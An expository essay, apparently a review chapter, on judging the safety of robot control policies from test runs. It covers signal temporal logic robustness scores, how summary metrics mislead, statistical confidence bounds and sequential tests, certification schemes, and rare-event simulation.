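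A margin usually doesn't account for how the robot moves, either. A robot 0.6 m from a wall has the same 0.1 m margin outside the half-metre zone whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) points out that inaccurate margins for the inequalities make the score for the whole formula inaccurate. It proposes basing each margin on the probability that the condition will hold in the near future. This requires a model of the robot's motion, which an outside regulator may not have.

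An "if … then" rule can also pass because the "if" part is never met. In an example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time units. In one recording the request never gets above 2, so the system never has to respond, yet the run passes with a score of 1. A variant of STL that separates inputs from outputs flags such passes by giving them an infinite score.

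ROVER's rule about lingering near obstacles has this form. A robot that stays 3 m from everything passes with a score of at least 2.5, even though it never had to move away from an obstacle. Adding scores together would let that one run offset ten runs as bad as the worst one in the TurtleBot experiment.

Ending a recording too early can cause the opposite mistake, because "eventually", as defined above, covers only the recorded moments. Suppose the TurtleBot reaches a target 0.4 m from a wall, and the run ends ten steps after it entered the half-metre zone. The robot has not moved away by then, so the formula counts a violation even though 40 steps remained. The step counter from the previous section would pass the same run. A regulator can avoid this by recording for another 50 steps or by agreeing in advance how to treat unfinished deadlines.

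Finally, a high score may only mean that the rule is easy to satisfy. *TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues), the paper behind the software that computes ROVER's scores, gives the example of a vehicle that slows to a speed of 8 within six seconds of starting a turn. The same driving scores 0 if the rule sets the limit at 8, 2 if the limit is 10, and 992 if it is 1,000. Scores can therefore show which of two policies did better on one rule, but they can't show whether a policy follows that rule more carefully than another.

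### From a hundred scores to three

A batch of 100 runs gives 100 robustness values for each rule. ROVER reduces them to three. If $\rho_i$ is the score of run $i$, $N$ is the number of runs and $V$ is the set of runs that broke the rule, then:

$$\mathrm{TRV} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i \qquad \mathrm{LRV} = \min_i \rho_i \qquad \mathrm{AVRV} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} \rho_i$$

TRV is the total of the runs' scores, LRV is the lowest score, and AVRV is the average score of the runs that broke the rule. Suppose four runs score 10, 2, −3 and −5. TRV is 4, LRV is −5 and AVRV is −4. The total is positive even though half of the runs broke the rule.

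*Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRV and LRV as ways to combine the scores of several formulas on a single run. In that version, the computer learns ten STL formulas, each of which predicts from sensor data whether a car is about to do something unsafe. Total Robustness Voting (TRV) adds up the ten scores, and Largest Robustness Voting (LRV) uses the score furthest from zero in either direction. In a car-following test, both methods caught an average of 53 of the 69 unsafe runs, while none of three older methods caught more than two.

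Sakano and colleagues did the reverse, using one formula and many runs. They also redefined LRV as the lowest score instead of the score furthest from zero, although the L originally stood for "largest". The success of the voting methods is therefore not evidence that TRV and LRV summarize a robot's safety well.

### Two robots before and after retraining

In the *Mario Kart* experiment, the designers trained a driver on one circuit with no opponents. The driver was rewarded for passing checkpoints, not standing still, staying on drivable ground and finishing quickly. The designers then recorded 100 laps. The driver cut across the dirt in many of them and exceeded the speed limit in most.

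The designers increased the penalty for long spells off the track and added a penalty for speeding that grew with the amount over the limit. Both conflicted with the reward for quick laps, which encourages fast driving and shortcuts. The researchers, acting as regulators, recommended putting safety ahead of lap time, so the designers also reduced the penalty for slow laps. They then retrained the driver and recorded another 100 laps.

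The TurtleBot experiment had the same design. In each simulated run, the robot started in the middle of a room with fixed obstacles and drove to a random target. Between the two batches of 100 runs, the designers raised the obstacle penalty and added a small penalty for changes in angular acceleration, which makes the steering smoother. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied each rule.

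| Rule | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% | 53 |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | 91 |
| Kart: wait to accelerate in a sharp turn | 87% | 95% | 8 |
| TurtleBot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% | 36% | 27 |
| TurtleBot: reach the target within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | 36 |
| TurtleBot: move away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45% | 67% | 22 |

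The kart ended up following the rules fairly well, but the TurtleBot still broke the sharp-turn rule in 64 of 100 runs and lingered near obstacles in 33. After retraining, the TurtleBot reached its target in 87 runs, though only 54 of these were within the time limit.

Sakano and colleagues often express the gains as relative increases, which makes some of them look larger. The sharp-turn rule's "300% increase" is a rise from 9% to 36%, and the track rule's 1,138% is a rise from 8% to 99%. Percentage points are better for a regulator, who needs to know how often the robot still fails.

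### Checking the published figures

The revised paper gives an average gain of 43.8 percentage points over the six rules. Its tables give a lower figure:

$$\frac{53 + 91 + 8 + 27 + 36 + 22}{6} = 39.5$$

The difference probably comes from a caption that gives the sharp-turn gain as 53 points instead of 27. Using 53 in the sum gives an average of 43.8. The table supports a gain of 27 points (36 minus 9).

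The abstract also gives a "real-world" improvement of 27%. This matches the sharp-turn gain in the simulation table, but the paper gives no pass rate for the physical test. In that test, the robot started in a corner of an enclosure 2.5 m square, with a target one metre ahead and one metre to the left. The original policy often failed to reach the target and the retrained one succeeded. The result is encouraging, but Sakano and colleagues don't say how many times they ran either policy and give no STL scores for the physical runs, so readers can't calculate a 27% improvement from the test.

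Scoring the physical runs would also have required new rules. In the 5 m square simulated room, 36% of the floor lay within half a metre of a wall, compared with 64% in the smaller physical enclosure. The robot also moved at half speed, so it travelled half as far in 50 steps. If walls count as obstacles, the half-metre rule would have been much harder to keep in the enclosure, and a lower pass rate would not have meant a worse policy.

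The text of the 2025 version also contains a smaller error. It says that the first TurtleBot policy kept the obstacle rule in 18% of runs, but the table gives 45%, and 18% is the figure for the time limit. The table is almost certainly right, because a rise from 18% to 67% would have produced a much smaller p-value than the 0.0066 the researchers report for this rule.

All six rates rose, so none of this changes the direction of the results. It does mean a reader should use the figures in the tables and ignore the headline average.

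### Why the pass rates rose

Sakano and colleagues attribute the gains to their method, in which the regulator's scores guide the designers' changes. But the designers changed the reward and trained the policy further at the same time, so extra training alone might have produced some of the improvement. The experiments had no control to show how much. A suitable control would have been a copy of the original policy given the same amount of extra training under the old reward.

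This is a particular problem for the TurtleBot. Its first policy had trained for only 500 episodes, and the researchers describe it as not well trained, so the few hundred episodes they then added were a large increase. The time limit is the clearest reason for doubt. The share of runs that met it tripled, even though the designers added no reward for arriving sooner. Smoother steering may have shortened the routes, but a half-trained robot would probably have become better at finding its target just with more training.

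The kart's speed limit is better evidence. The original reward favored quick laps and had no penalty for speeding, so more training under it probably wouldn't have slowed the kart down. When the designers added a speeding penalty, the pass rate rose from 30% to 83%, and the penalty very probably caused most of that increase. The track rule falls in between, because the original reward already discouraged leaving the track and more training might have strengthened the effect.

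Retraining for safety did not make the kart slower, at least by the lap rule in the 2025 version. The share of laps under 1,100 steps rose from 86% to 100%, even though the designers had relaxed the penalty for slow laps. Staying off the dirt may have helped. Mario's top speed in the 100cc class is 911 on the track and 580 off it, according to TASVideos' *Super Mario Kart Game Physics*, a fan-maintained reference page.

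The researchers tested each change for statistical significance with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all 200 scores together and checks whether one batch tends to rank higher. Every difference in the 2025 version passed. This makes it unlikely that the two policies were equally good and the second batch was just lucky. It doesn't show what made the second policy better, and it doesn't show that the method would work again. Training is partly random, so two policies with the same reward can turn out differently, and each experiment compared only one policy with one successor. Recording 1,000 runs of each would not have helped with this. Repeating the training ten times would have. (A later section deals with the uncertainty in the pass rates themselves.)

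The same people also acted as both regulator and designer. A real regulator wouldn't see the reward, and a real designer would have to use the scores and a recommendation to work out what to change. Here, whoever wrote the speed rule could also know that the reward favoured quick laps. The experiments therefore show that the calculations work and that changing the reward can improve the scores, but not whether two separate organisations could achieve the same by exchanging only what ROVER allows.

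### Where the summaries mislead

The pass rates are easy to interpret. The robustness metrics are supposed to add information about how safely the robot passed or how badly it failed. The 2025 tables give these values for the five rules that appear in both versions:

| Rule | TRV before | TRV after | LRV before | LRV after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | −13 | 1,008 | −12 | −10 |
| Return to the track | −1,740 | 80 | −19 | −19 |
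| Sharp turns | −1.43 | −0.45 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Time limit | −39.6 | −13.87 | −1.65 | −0.88 |
| Obstacles | 2.05 | 10.09 | −0.23 | −0.23 |

Sakano and colleagues define TRV as a sum but report it as "average performance". The numbers in the table must be sums, because the sharp-turn scores can't average −1.43 if the lowest is −0.03. Dividing by 100 gives the average score per run, which is −17.4 for the track rule before retraining.

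The track rule's TRV looks dramatic but adds nothing to the pass rate. The figures fit a simple pattern in which every pass scores 1 and every failure scores −19. With 8 passes and 92 failures:

$$8 \times 1 - 92 \times 19 = -1740$$

With 99 passes and one failure, the same sum gives 80. If $n$ of the 100 runs pass, TRV is $20n - 1900$, so anyone who knows the pass rate can calculate it. A kart that came back one step late got the same −19 as a kart that never came back, probably because the ground under the kart is a category rather than a quantity. If the software represents track and dirt by code numbers, the difference between those numbers doesn't measure distance.

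For the speed limit, the scores do measure how close the passing runs came to failing, which the pass rate does not. After retraining, the 83 passing runs must have had an average margin of between 12 and 14, since the 17 failures can have subtracted at most 10 each from the total. The typical passing kart therefore peaked only about 1.5% below the limit, and a slightly lower limit could have turned many passes into failures.

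The obstacle rule shows how a total can hide failures. Before retraining, 55 of the 100 runs broke the rule, but its TRV was still positive, at 2.05, because runs that kept well away from obstacles made up for those that lingered near them. This doesn't fit Sakano and colleagues' statement that a higher TRV indicates a comfortable margin in most scenarios.

LRV is not affected by this, because no number of good runs can raise it. It is useful for the obstacle rule, where it can be read as a distance. If the robot must get back to half a metre from an obstacle, a score of −0.23 means that in the worst run it stayed within 27 cm of an obstacle for more than 50 steps. But LRV stayed the same for three of the five rules while their pass rates rose, partly because it depends on a single run out of 100 and partly because some violations can't get any worse. Every failure of the track rule scores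 −19. The TurtleBot has only five turning rates, so it can exceed the turning limit only by certain amounts.

The speed limit may have a similar floor. If the driver was Mario without the coins that raise his top speed, and the speeds were recorded in the game's own units, then a limit of 900 is only 11 below his top speed. The kart would then have been going almost at top speed during the worst violation both before (−12) and after (−10), and the small change in LRV would reflect the game's top speed rather than the driver's caution.

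LRV also depends on the number of runs. Adding runs to a batch can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a robot tested 1,000 times would tend to get a worse LRV than an identical robot tested 100 times. A regulator should compare LRVs only between batches of the same size.

AVRV, which the revised version added, has a different weakness. On one rule it worsened from −1.56 to −2.13 even though the pass rate rose. This can happen without any run getting worse. Suppose ten runs break a rule, eight by 1 and two by 4, so that AVRV is −1.6. If retraining fixes the eight mild violations and leaves the other two unchanged, AVRV drops to −4.

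In ROVER's case the total amount of violation must have fallen. The average violation grew by about 37%, so a 27% drop in the number of failures would have kept the total level, and the drop was larger than that on all six rules. A regulator who saw only AVRV would conclude that the robot had become less safe, so it makes sense to read AVRV together with the number of failures. It could still be a useful warning that the remaining failures are the serious ones.

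### Adding different rules together

A regulator with several rules may want one overall score. The revised paper offers a weighted safety score, S(π), which combines the three metrics for each rule $j$ using a weight $w_j$. In the notation used here, it amounts to:

$$S(\pi) = \sum_j w_j\,\big(\mathrm{TRV}_j,\ \mathrm{LRV}_j,\ \mathrm{AVRV}_j\big)$$

The weights are supposed to express how important each rule is. For example, a regulator might give the obstacle rule ten times the weight of the sharp-turn rule, since a collision can injure someone and a sharp turn only wears out a wheel.

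But robustness values have units, so adding scores for different rules can combine unlike quantities. The kart's speed scores are in metres per minute, the TurtleBot's obstacle scores are in metres, and its turning scores are in units of turning rate. In the 2025 figures, retraining raised the TurtleBot's TRV by 0.98 for sharp turns, 25.73 for the time limit and 8.04 for obstacles. With equal weights, the sharp-turn rule would contribute less than 3% of the total improvement, a share that depends on the units rather than on the rule's importance.

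If the regulator measured distances in centimetres, the obstacle rule's contribution would rise from 8.04 to 804, about 97% of the total, even though the robot's behaviour would be the same. To keep the total unchanged, the regulator would have to divide the obstacle rule's weight by 100. Each weight therefore both sets a rule's importance and converts its units, and a reader who sees only the weight can't separate the two effects.

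Nesterini and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling every variable to run from 0 to 1 before learning their formulas, so that each would have the same weight. ROVER could do the same, but someone would have to choose the range. Doubling the range for distance from 5 m to 10 m would halve every obstacle score. A regulator might do better to divide each score by an amount that matters in practice, such as the smallest shortfall in distance that could lead to an injury. A score of −2 would then mean twice that shortfall. Dividing this way would not work for the track rule, because its −19 doesn't measure an amount of anything.

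Even with sensible units, S(π) as written is a triple, not a single number, because each term contains three metrics. Suppose one policy scores (50, −4, −2) and another scores (30, −1, −1). The first has the better total, but the second has milder violations. To decide which is safer, the regulator needs another rule, such as comparing worst violations first, or a second set of weights to combine the three metrics. Neither choice follows from STL, and if worst violations are compared first, a single bad run could outweigh 99 good ones.

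## How much a finite number of trials can show

After retraining, the *Mario Kart* driver kept the return-to-track rule in 99 of 100 laps. Another hundred laps by the same driver might have contained no violations, or three. A regulator cares about how often the driver would break the rule over all the laps it might ever drive. The test laps only give an estimate of that rate, so it is useful to work out how high the true rate could be, given the results.

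### A clean record and a single failure

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot fails in any one run, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance that it passes $N$ runs in a row is $(1-p)^N$. A robot that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, so 20 clean runs do little to rule out a 10% failure rate. By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would produce a record this good less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is:

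$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

This $p_{\max}$ is the *upper confidence bound* at 95% confidence. For 59 clean runs it is 4.95%, and for 100 it is 2.95%. For larger $N$ it is close to $3/N$, so a regulator who wants to show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 runs needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The 95% means that if regulators used this method on many robots, the bound would be too low in at most 5% of tests. It is not the probability that this particular robot is safe enough, which also depends on how common unsafe robots are among those that designers submit.

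One failure in 100 runs requires a slightly longer sum. The regulator now looks for the rate at which a robot would have a 5% chance of failing at most once:

$$(1-p)^{100} + 100\,p\,(1-p)^{99} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 4.7%, so the kart's observed violation rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate more than four times as high. The same calculation works for any number of failures, and statisticians call the result the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end depends only on the number of runs and failures, so the size of the network does not affect it.

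### From the worst score to the next run

A similar argument gives a meaning to the lowest robustness value in a batch, which ROVER calls LRV. Imagine ranking all the runs the robot could ever produce by score and marking off the worst 3%. The chance that 100 independent runs all miss that worst 3% is $0.97^{100}$, or just under 5%. Otherwise at least one run falls inside it, and then no more than 3% of all possible runs can score below the lowest recorded value. In general, if $r^*$ is the lowest of $N$ scores:

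$$\text{with confidence } 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N:\quad P(\text{next run scores at least } r^*) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, prove this for black-box systems with unknown noise. Their proof uses Value-at-Risk, a measure from finance that gives the loss an investor will stay below with a chosen probability. As a check, they drew 5,000 samples at a time from three known distributions and calculated 360 such bounds, all of which held. *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition* (2023) uses the same result for a robot that scoops up granular material.

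The TurtleBot's worst score (LRV) on the obstacle rule was −0.23 over 100 simulated runs. If those runs were independent, the regulator can be 95% confident that at least 97% of further runs in the same room would score −0.23 or better. The bound doesn't limit how badly the other 3% could score. For the worst score in 1,000 runs, the figure would be about 99.7%.

Akella and colleagues choose each starting condition at random, with every possibility equally likely. Their bound therefore covers the share of possible starting conditions that lead to trouble. If people mostly start the robot beside a wall, the share of their runs that lead to trouble could be quite different.

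### Ten thousand runs of a sealed policy

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough recent use of such bounds, in a test procedure for sealed policies. The paper considers a buyer, such as a telecoms operator, who can only send the policy observations and see which actions it returns.

CORE-RL counts a run as a failure if the policy misses its task or exceeds a budget for safety violations. Using both criteria prevents a policy from passing by ending every run immediately, which breaks no safety rules, or by completing its tasks while ignoring the safety rules.

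GS and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots: a four-legged walker with a speed limit, and a car and a simple "point" robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without an extra penalty for safety violations (the Lagrangian versions). They froze all twelve policies and ran each 10,000 times per setting. A policy passes in a setting only if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. The table gives the observed failure rates without added noise.

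| Training method | Walker | Car | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.13% | 19.52% | 10.60% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 80.93% | 13.69% | 7.75% |
| TRPO | 99.88% | 19.70% | 12.28% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 4.60% | 2.87% |

Of the twelve, only the TRPO-Lagrangian walker and point robot passed, with bounds of 1.04% and 3.28% respectively. The ordinary TRPO walker shows why the combined definition matters, since it failed at its task in only 1.46% of runs but broke the safety budget in 99.78%.

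The TRPO-Lagrangian car's observed rate of 4.60% was below the 5% limit, but it failed because its upper bound was 5.10%. The verdict means only that 10,000 runs could not rule out a rate above 5%, not that the rate was above 5%. At the same observed rate, about 16,000 runs would have been enough for a pass. The car would also have passed if the buyer had tested the task and safety separately, since the bounds were 1.95% and 3.41%.

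The 5.10% also depends on how many settings the researchers tested. They wanted 90% confidence that all nine bounds in a group were right at once, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which allowed each bound a ninth of the 10% chance of error. A bound for the car without noise alone would have been below 5%, even at 95% confidence. When the researchers included the same 460 failures in a group of twelve settings, the bound rose to 5.13%. The correction is sound, but it requires the buyer to fix the list of settings before looking at the results.

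The safety budget matters more than any of this. It was 100 in the main tests, and the researchers used the same runs to recalculate the results for other values. Under the mildest kind of noise, the point robot's average bound was 3.3% with a budget of 100, 19.9% with 50 and 47.5% with 25. The buyer cannot determine the right budget by adding more runs.

### A map of safe conditions

The buyer also needs to know how much disturbance a policy can tolerate. GS and colleagues add random errors to what the policy observes, to what it commands, or to both, and repeat the 10,000 runs for each combination. The settings that pass make up the policy's operational design domain. For the TRPO-Lagrangian point robot, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, the failure rates were:

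| | No command noise | 5% command noise | 10% command noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor noise | 2.87% | 3.10% | 2.96% |
| 5% sensor noise | 38.89% | 39.65% | 39.55% |
| 10% sensor noise | 67.39% | 67.28% | 68.15% |

Only the top row passes. Errors in the commands hardly affect this robot, presumably because it measures the result at the next step and corrects for it. Errors in its sensor readings do far more harm, and under the strongest noise it fails in 68% of runs. A buyer who tested it only in a simulator without noise would have approved it.

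The map has no results between 0 and 5% sensor noise, so a buyer whose sensors have 1% noise can't tell from it whether the robot is safe to use. In an "adversarial" test with errors of up to 6%, the point robot still failed only about 3% of the time. A map based on that test would give a buyer false comfort, because a worst-case attacker should do at least as much harm as random errors of a similar size. Either the attack was weak or the percentages measure different things.

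Settings close to the limit can also pass or fail by chance. Two further batches of 10,000 runs of the car without noise gave failure rates of 4.81% and 4.59%. The car had failed without command noise but passed with a little, at a failure rate of 4.44%. The researchers describe the car as unreliable when its commands arrive late, but their table shows it certified in seven of the twelve settings in that group, including all six with the longer delays.

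CORE-RL also bounds the average reward, using *Hoeffding's inequality*. This works for any quantity with a known minimum $a$ and maximum $b$, whatever its distribution:

$$\text{true average} \;\ge\; \text{observed average} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here δ is the permitted chance of error. With 10,000 runs and the correction for nine settings, the square root is 0.015. The point robot's average reward was 21.72, but the lower bound was −278.27, which implies that the researchers allowed for a reward range of about 20,000. Under the strongest noise, the average fell to 0.95 and the bound to −299.04. The margin of 300 is much larger than the difference in reward between a robot that works and one that doesn't. Reducing it to 3 would take 100 million runs, or a good argument for a much narrower range. For the walker, whose average reward was 2,863, the same margin leaves a useful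 bound of 2,563.

### Deciding when to stop

Ten thousand runs are often more than a tester needs. GS and colleagues calculate how many would certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence in a single setting:

| Failures seen | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

They suggest adding runs only while a pass still looks possible. This saves effort, but it breaks the guarantee if the tester uses the same table each time they check the results. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 9.9% chance of passing all 45 runs. Extending the test to 77 runs after a single failure gives the policy another 4.6% chance of passing. This brings the total risk of a wrong approval to 14.5%, above the intended 10%, and each further extension increases it.

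Sequential tests solve this problem. They come from *statistical model checking*, which uses sample runs to decide whether a system satisfies a temporal-logic formula with at least a given probability. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes one such test, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each run, the tester calculates how much more likely the results so far would be for a bad robot than for a good one, and stops when the ratio is high or low enough.

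A regulator might call a 1% failure rate good and a 5% rate bad, and aim for a 5% chance of error either way. Each pass multiplies the likelihood ratio of bad to good by 0.95/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 5. The regulator accepts the robot when the ratio falls to about 0.053 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19. A robot with no failures is accepted after 72 runs, and one failure adds about 39 more. The regulator rejects a robot that fails twice in its first eight runs.

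The test requires an *indifference region*, a range of true rates near the threshold for which the regulator accepts either answer. If a robot's true rate is 3%, which falls in this region, the test will eventually give an answer, but the stated error limits don't apply. Legay and Delahaye note that such methods work only if the true probability is some distance from the threshold. The CORE-RL car was close to it.

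### One failure in a billion hours

In Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority and the developer share the work of this kind of test. The authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the input domain, meaning the range of glare, sensor noise and other variation that the system must handle. The developer then runs the statistical test, and the system gets a certificate if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the acceptable probability.

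The separation is useful because the acceptable rate is a value judgement. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for mobility. If an authority publishes the rate in advance, people who will live with the system can object to that rate, and anyone can check the certificate by repeating the test. The developer still has a stake in the result, but an authority could reduce this problem by drawing the random test cases itself.

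Their worked example is an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow a target from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than $10^{-9}$ times per hour, and they want 99% confidence. If each sample is an independent trial and none fails, the zero-failure bound requires:

$$N \approx \frac{\ln(100)}{10^{-9}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{9}$$

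That is 4.6 billion clean trials. If each trial were an hour of driving, a single car would need about 525,000 years. A computer that tested a million images a second would finish 4.6 billion in 77 minutes, which makes the target look achievable.

However, Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, and it requires far more:

$$N \approx \frac{\ln(100)}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

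The same computer would need about 73,000 years. The number of trials required by the zero-failure bound grows with $1/p$ because the bound accounts for the low variance of rare events. Hoeffding's inequality does not, so the number of trials it requires grows with $1/p^2$. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and say that the sample size is easy to calculate in advance, but they do not give the number.

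Their tool for single images, RoMA, is meant to avoid having to observe failures. It fits a normal curve to the network's confidence scores and uses the curve to estimate how often the score for a wrong answer would get too high. A probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the centre of the curve. A few thousand samples can confirm that the curve fits near the middle, but they contain almost no information about whether it fits that far out. The companion tool, gRoMA, then averages the results over many images and adds a Hoeffding margin. With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, the margin alone is about 1.5%, which is 15 million times the target.

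The target is a rate per hour, but the test measures a rate per altered image, and a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. To compare the two, someone has to work out how many misread images cause a braking failure. The test also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it would leave out a pedestrian whom the network misses in clear conditions.

The braking example contains no measured failure rate and no certificate. Levy and Perl present it as a proof of concept and leave tests on a real system to future work. Their two-stage scheme would work with a target of one failure in 1,000 runs, but the statistics they propose can't provide the evidence for a target of $10^{-9}$. Aviation does not rely on counting failures alone. The DO-178 standard for aircraft software, which Levy and Perl take as a model, requires developers to document and trace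 the whole development process.

### Traces that nobody planned

So far the tester has been able to order more runs. An authority that receives logs from robots already in use has to work with whatever traces exist. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004), in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, proposed a method for this situation. ("Black box" in their work means a system that the examiner can't run on demand, whether or not its internals are visible.)

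The program VeStA takes a fixed set of traces and a claim such as "the robot reaches its goal in time with probability at least 0.9". It outputs that the claim holds, that the claim does not hold, or that the result is undecided. Each definite answer comes with a *p-value*, the chance of seeing evidence at least this strong if the opposite were true. In one example, a simulated robot and a janitor move around a grid, and VeStA's output was that the robot met its requirement on grids of up to 13 by 13 squares. Close to that size, VeStA needed many more traces because the true probability was close to 0.9.

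In *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* (2005), Younes argued, among other objections, that Sen and colleagues had confused a p-value, which measures how surprising one set of traces would be, with a limit on how often the method gives wrong answers. Younes said they did this when checking claims that contain another probability claim, such as "with probability 0.9, the robot stays in places from which it can probably call for help".

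To check such nested claims, VeStA also treats the rest of a trace after a given state as a fresh sample from that state. This is valid only if the system has the Markov property, meaning that its future depends on its present state and not on how it got there. A robot's logs may record its position but not its motor temperature. A robot that enters a corridor after an hour of climbing ramps may then behave differently from one that starts there cold, even though their recorded states are identical.

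Younes also objected to the claim by Sen and colleagues that VeStA was faster than an earlier method in some cases, at p-values of around $10^{-8}$. Sen had told Younes that they chose the sample sizes by hand after earlier trials. VeStA was therefore given its number of runs in advance, while the earlier method had to determine how many it needed to guarantee a chosen error rate.

The most important objection for robot logs is that recordings can end too soon. In Younes's example, a system has to reach a certain state within 100 seconds with probability at least 0.9, but the true probability is 0.63. An examiner has 100 traces, all of which stop before 50 seconds. About 39 show the system reaching the state, and the other 61 are undecided. If the examiner discards the undecided traces, the record is 39 successes out of 39, and the examiner would accept the false claim with a p-value of 0.016,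 which looks like strong evidence. The examiner should instead keep the 61 traces and consider every way they might have ended. The p-value could then be almost anything between 0 and 1, so the traces don't show whether the claim is true.

Sen and colleagues had avoided this problem by assuming that every trace was long enough. Younes showed what to do when that is false. Legay and Delahaye agreed with Younes and described the earlier solution as incorrect. That is fair for nested claims but harsh for simple ones, since Younes accepted that the different threshold in his test was an improvement, not a correction of an unsound method. Both Younes and Sen's group acknowledge the main limit, which is that they cannot bound the error in advance. Passively collected traces can support or undermine a claim about a robot, but nobody can guarantee beforehand that they will be enough.

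### Making rare failures less rare

Even a tester who controls the tests can wait a very long time for a serious failure. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) gives roughly $1/(p e^2)$ as the number of ordinary simulations needed to estimate a failure probability $p$ with relative error $e$. If a car crashes once in a million simulated trips, estimating that rate to within 10% takes about 100 million trips.

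*Importance sampling* reduces the number of trials needed by making dangerous situations more common in the test and correcting the result afterwards. If a pedestrian steps out in one of every 10,000 real trips, a tester can put a pedestrian in half of 1,000 simulated trips. Ten collisions in those 500 trips would mean a 2% risk when a pedestrian steps out, or a risk of two in a million per ordinary trip from this cause. Seeing as many collisions in ordinary trips would take millions of trips.

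*Splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. The tester runs ordinary simulations, keeps those where the car came closest to another vehicle, and varies them to find closer approaches. If one trip in ten comes within 5 m, one in ten of those comes within 2 m, and so on through six stages, the last event has a probability of one in a million, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of about one in ten.

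Norden and colleagues used these ideas to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI, as a black box in simulated highway traffic. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations the ordinary method would need. OpenPilot had by then driven more than 10 million miles on real roads. At the simulated rate, it would have failed about 8,000 times over that distance, but the researchers knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Supervising drivers may have prevented most incidents, and some simulated failures may have been minor, but the simulator may also have been wrong.

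Both techniques depend on knowing how common each situation is in reality. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the tester assumed, the true risk from that situation is twice the estimate. An earlier paper, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), makes this dependence explicit by defining risk only under "standard traffic conditions".

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that some black-box versions of these methods can also badly underestimate a rare risk without any sign that something is wrong. For instance, a robot might collide with both chair legs and glass doors. If the method finds the chair legs early and concentrates on them, the estimate will stabilize while leaving out the glass doors. The paper proposes using a neural network to approximate the whole region of failures, then searching that region for the most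 likely ones.

A search for failures can sometimes also give a minimum probability that the system meets its specification, as in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (2020). The method assumes that a small change in the conditions can change the score only by a limited amount. This is reasonable for a smooth controller, but less so for a policy like the TurtleBot's, which might pass a box on the left or on the right depending on a millimetre's difference in its position.

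### Runs that fail together

Every bound above that depends on the number of runs assumes that the runs are independent. CORE-RL satisfies this by resetting its simulator and drawing new random noise for each run. Independence is harder to achieve in physical tests, because a hundred runs in one afternoon share a floor, a battery, a sensor calibration and perhaps a technician who always puts the robot down facing the same way.

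In the extreme case, a regulator tests a robot ten times in each of ten rooms, and the room alone determines whether the robot passes. The hundred clean runs then amount to ten observations, and the zero-failure bound for a new room is 26%, not the 3% that counting runs would give. Most real tests fall between this case and fully independent runs, and a regulator can learn more from the same hundred runs by testing twice in each of 50 rooms instead of ten times in each of ten.

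Fleet data have the same weakness on a larger scale. Forty thousand cars with identical software are not 40,000 independent drivers. If the software misreads a new type of road sign, it may do so in every car in the same week, and nobody could have predicted this from the clean months beforehand.

### When the world differs from the test

More runs reduce the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from testing in conditions that differ from those in use. Suppose a robot will spend 10% of its working life in situations that the test left out. After 100 clean runs, its overall failure rate could still be as high as 12.7%, because nothing is known about that 10%. After 10,000 clean runs, it could still be as high as 10.03%.

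CORE-RL shows that small changes to the car's surroundings can sharply raise a controller's failure rate. The PPO policy's failure rate rose from 20% in the original layout to 91% in a layout labelled "mild" and 68% in one labelled "hard". The TRPO-Lagrangian policy's rate rose from 4.6% to 19% and 16%. All four policies did worse in the mild layout than in the hard one, so even the researchers who designed the layouts misjudged which would be harder.

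Some differences between trials and deployment have no probability to estimate. Legay and Delahaye warn that statistical model checking doesn't work for systems that mix chance with free choices. People who share a pavement with a delivery robot make such choices. If teenagers discover that the robot stops whenever someone jumps in front of it, how often they jump will depend on how much they enjoy it, and test runs from before the discovery won't predict that.

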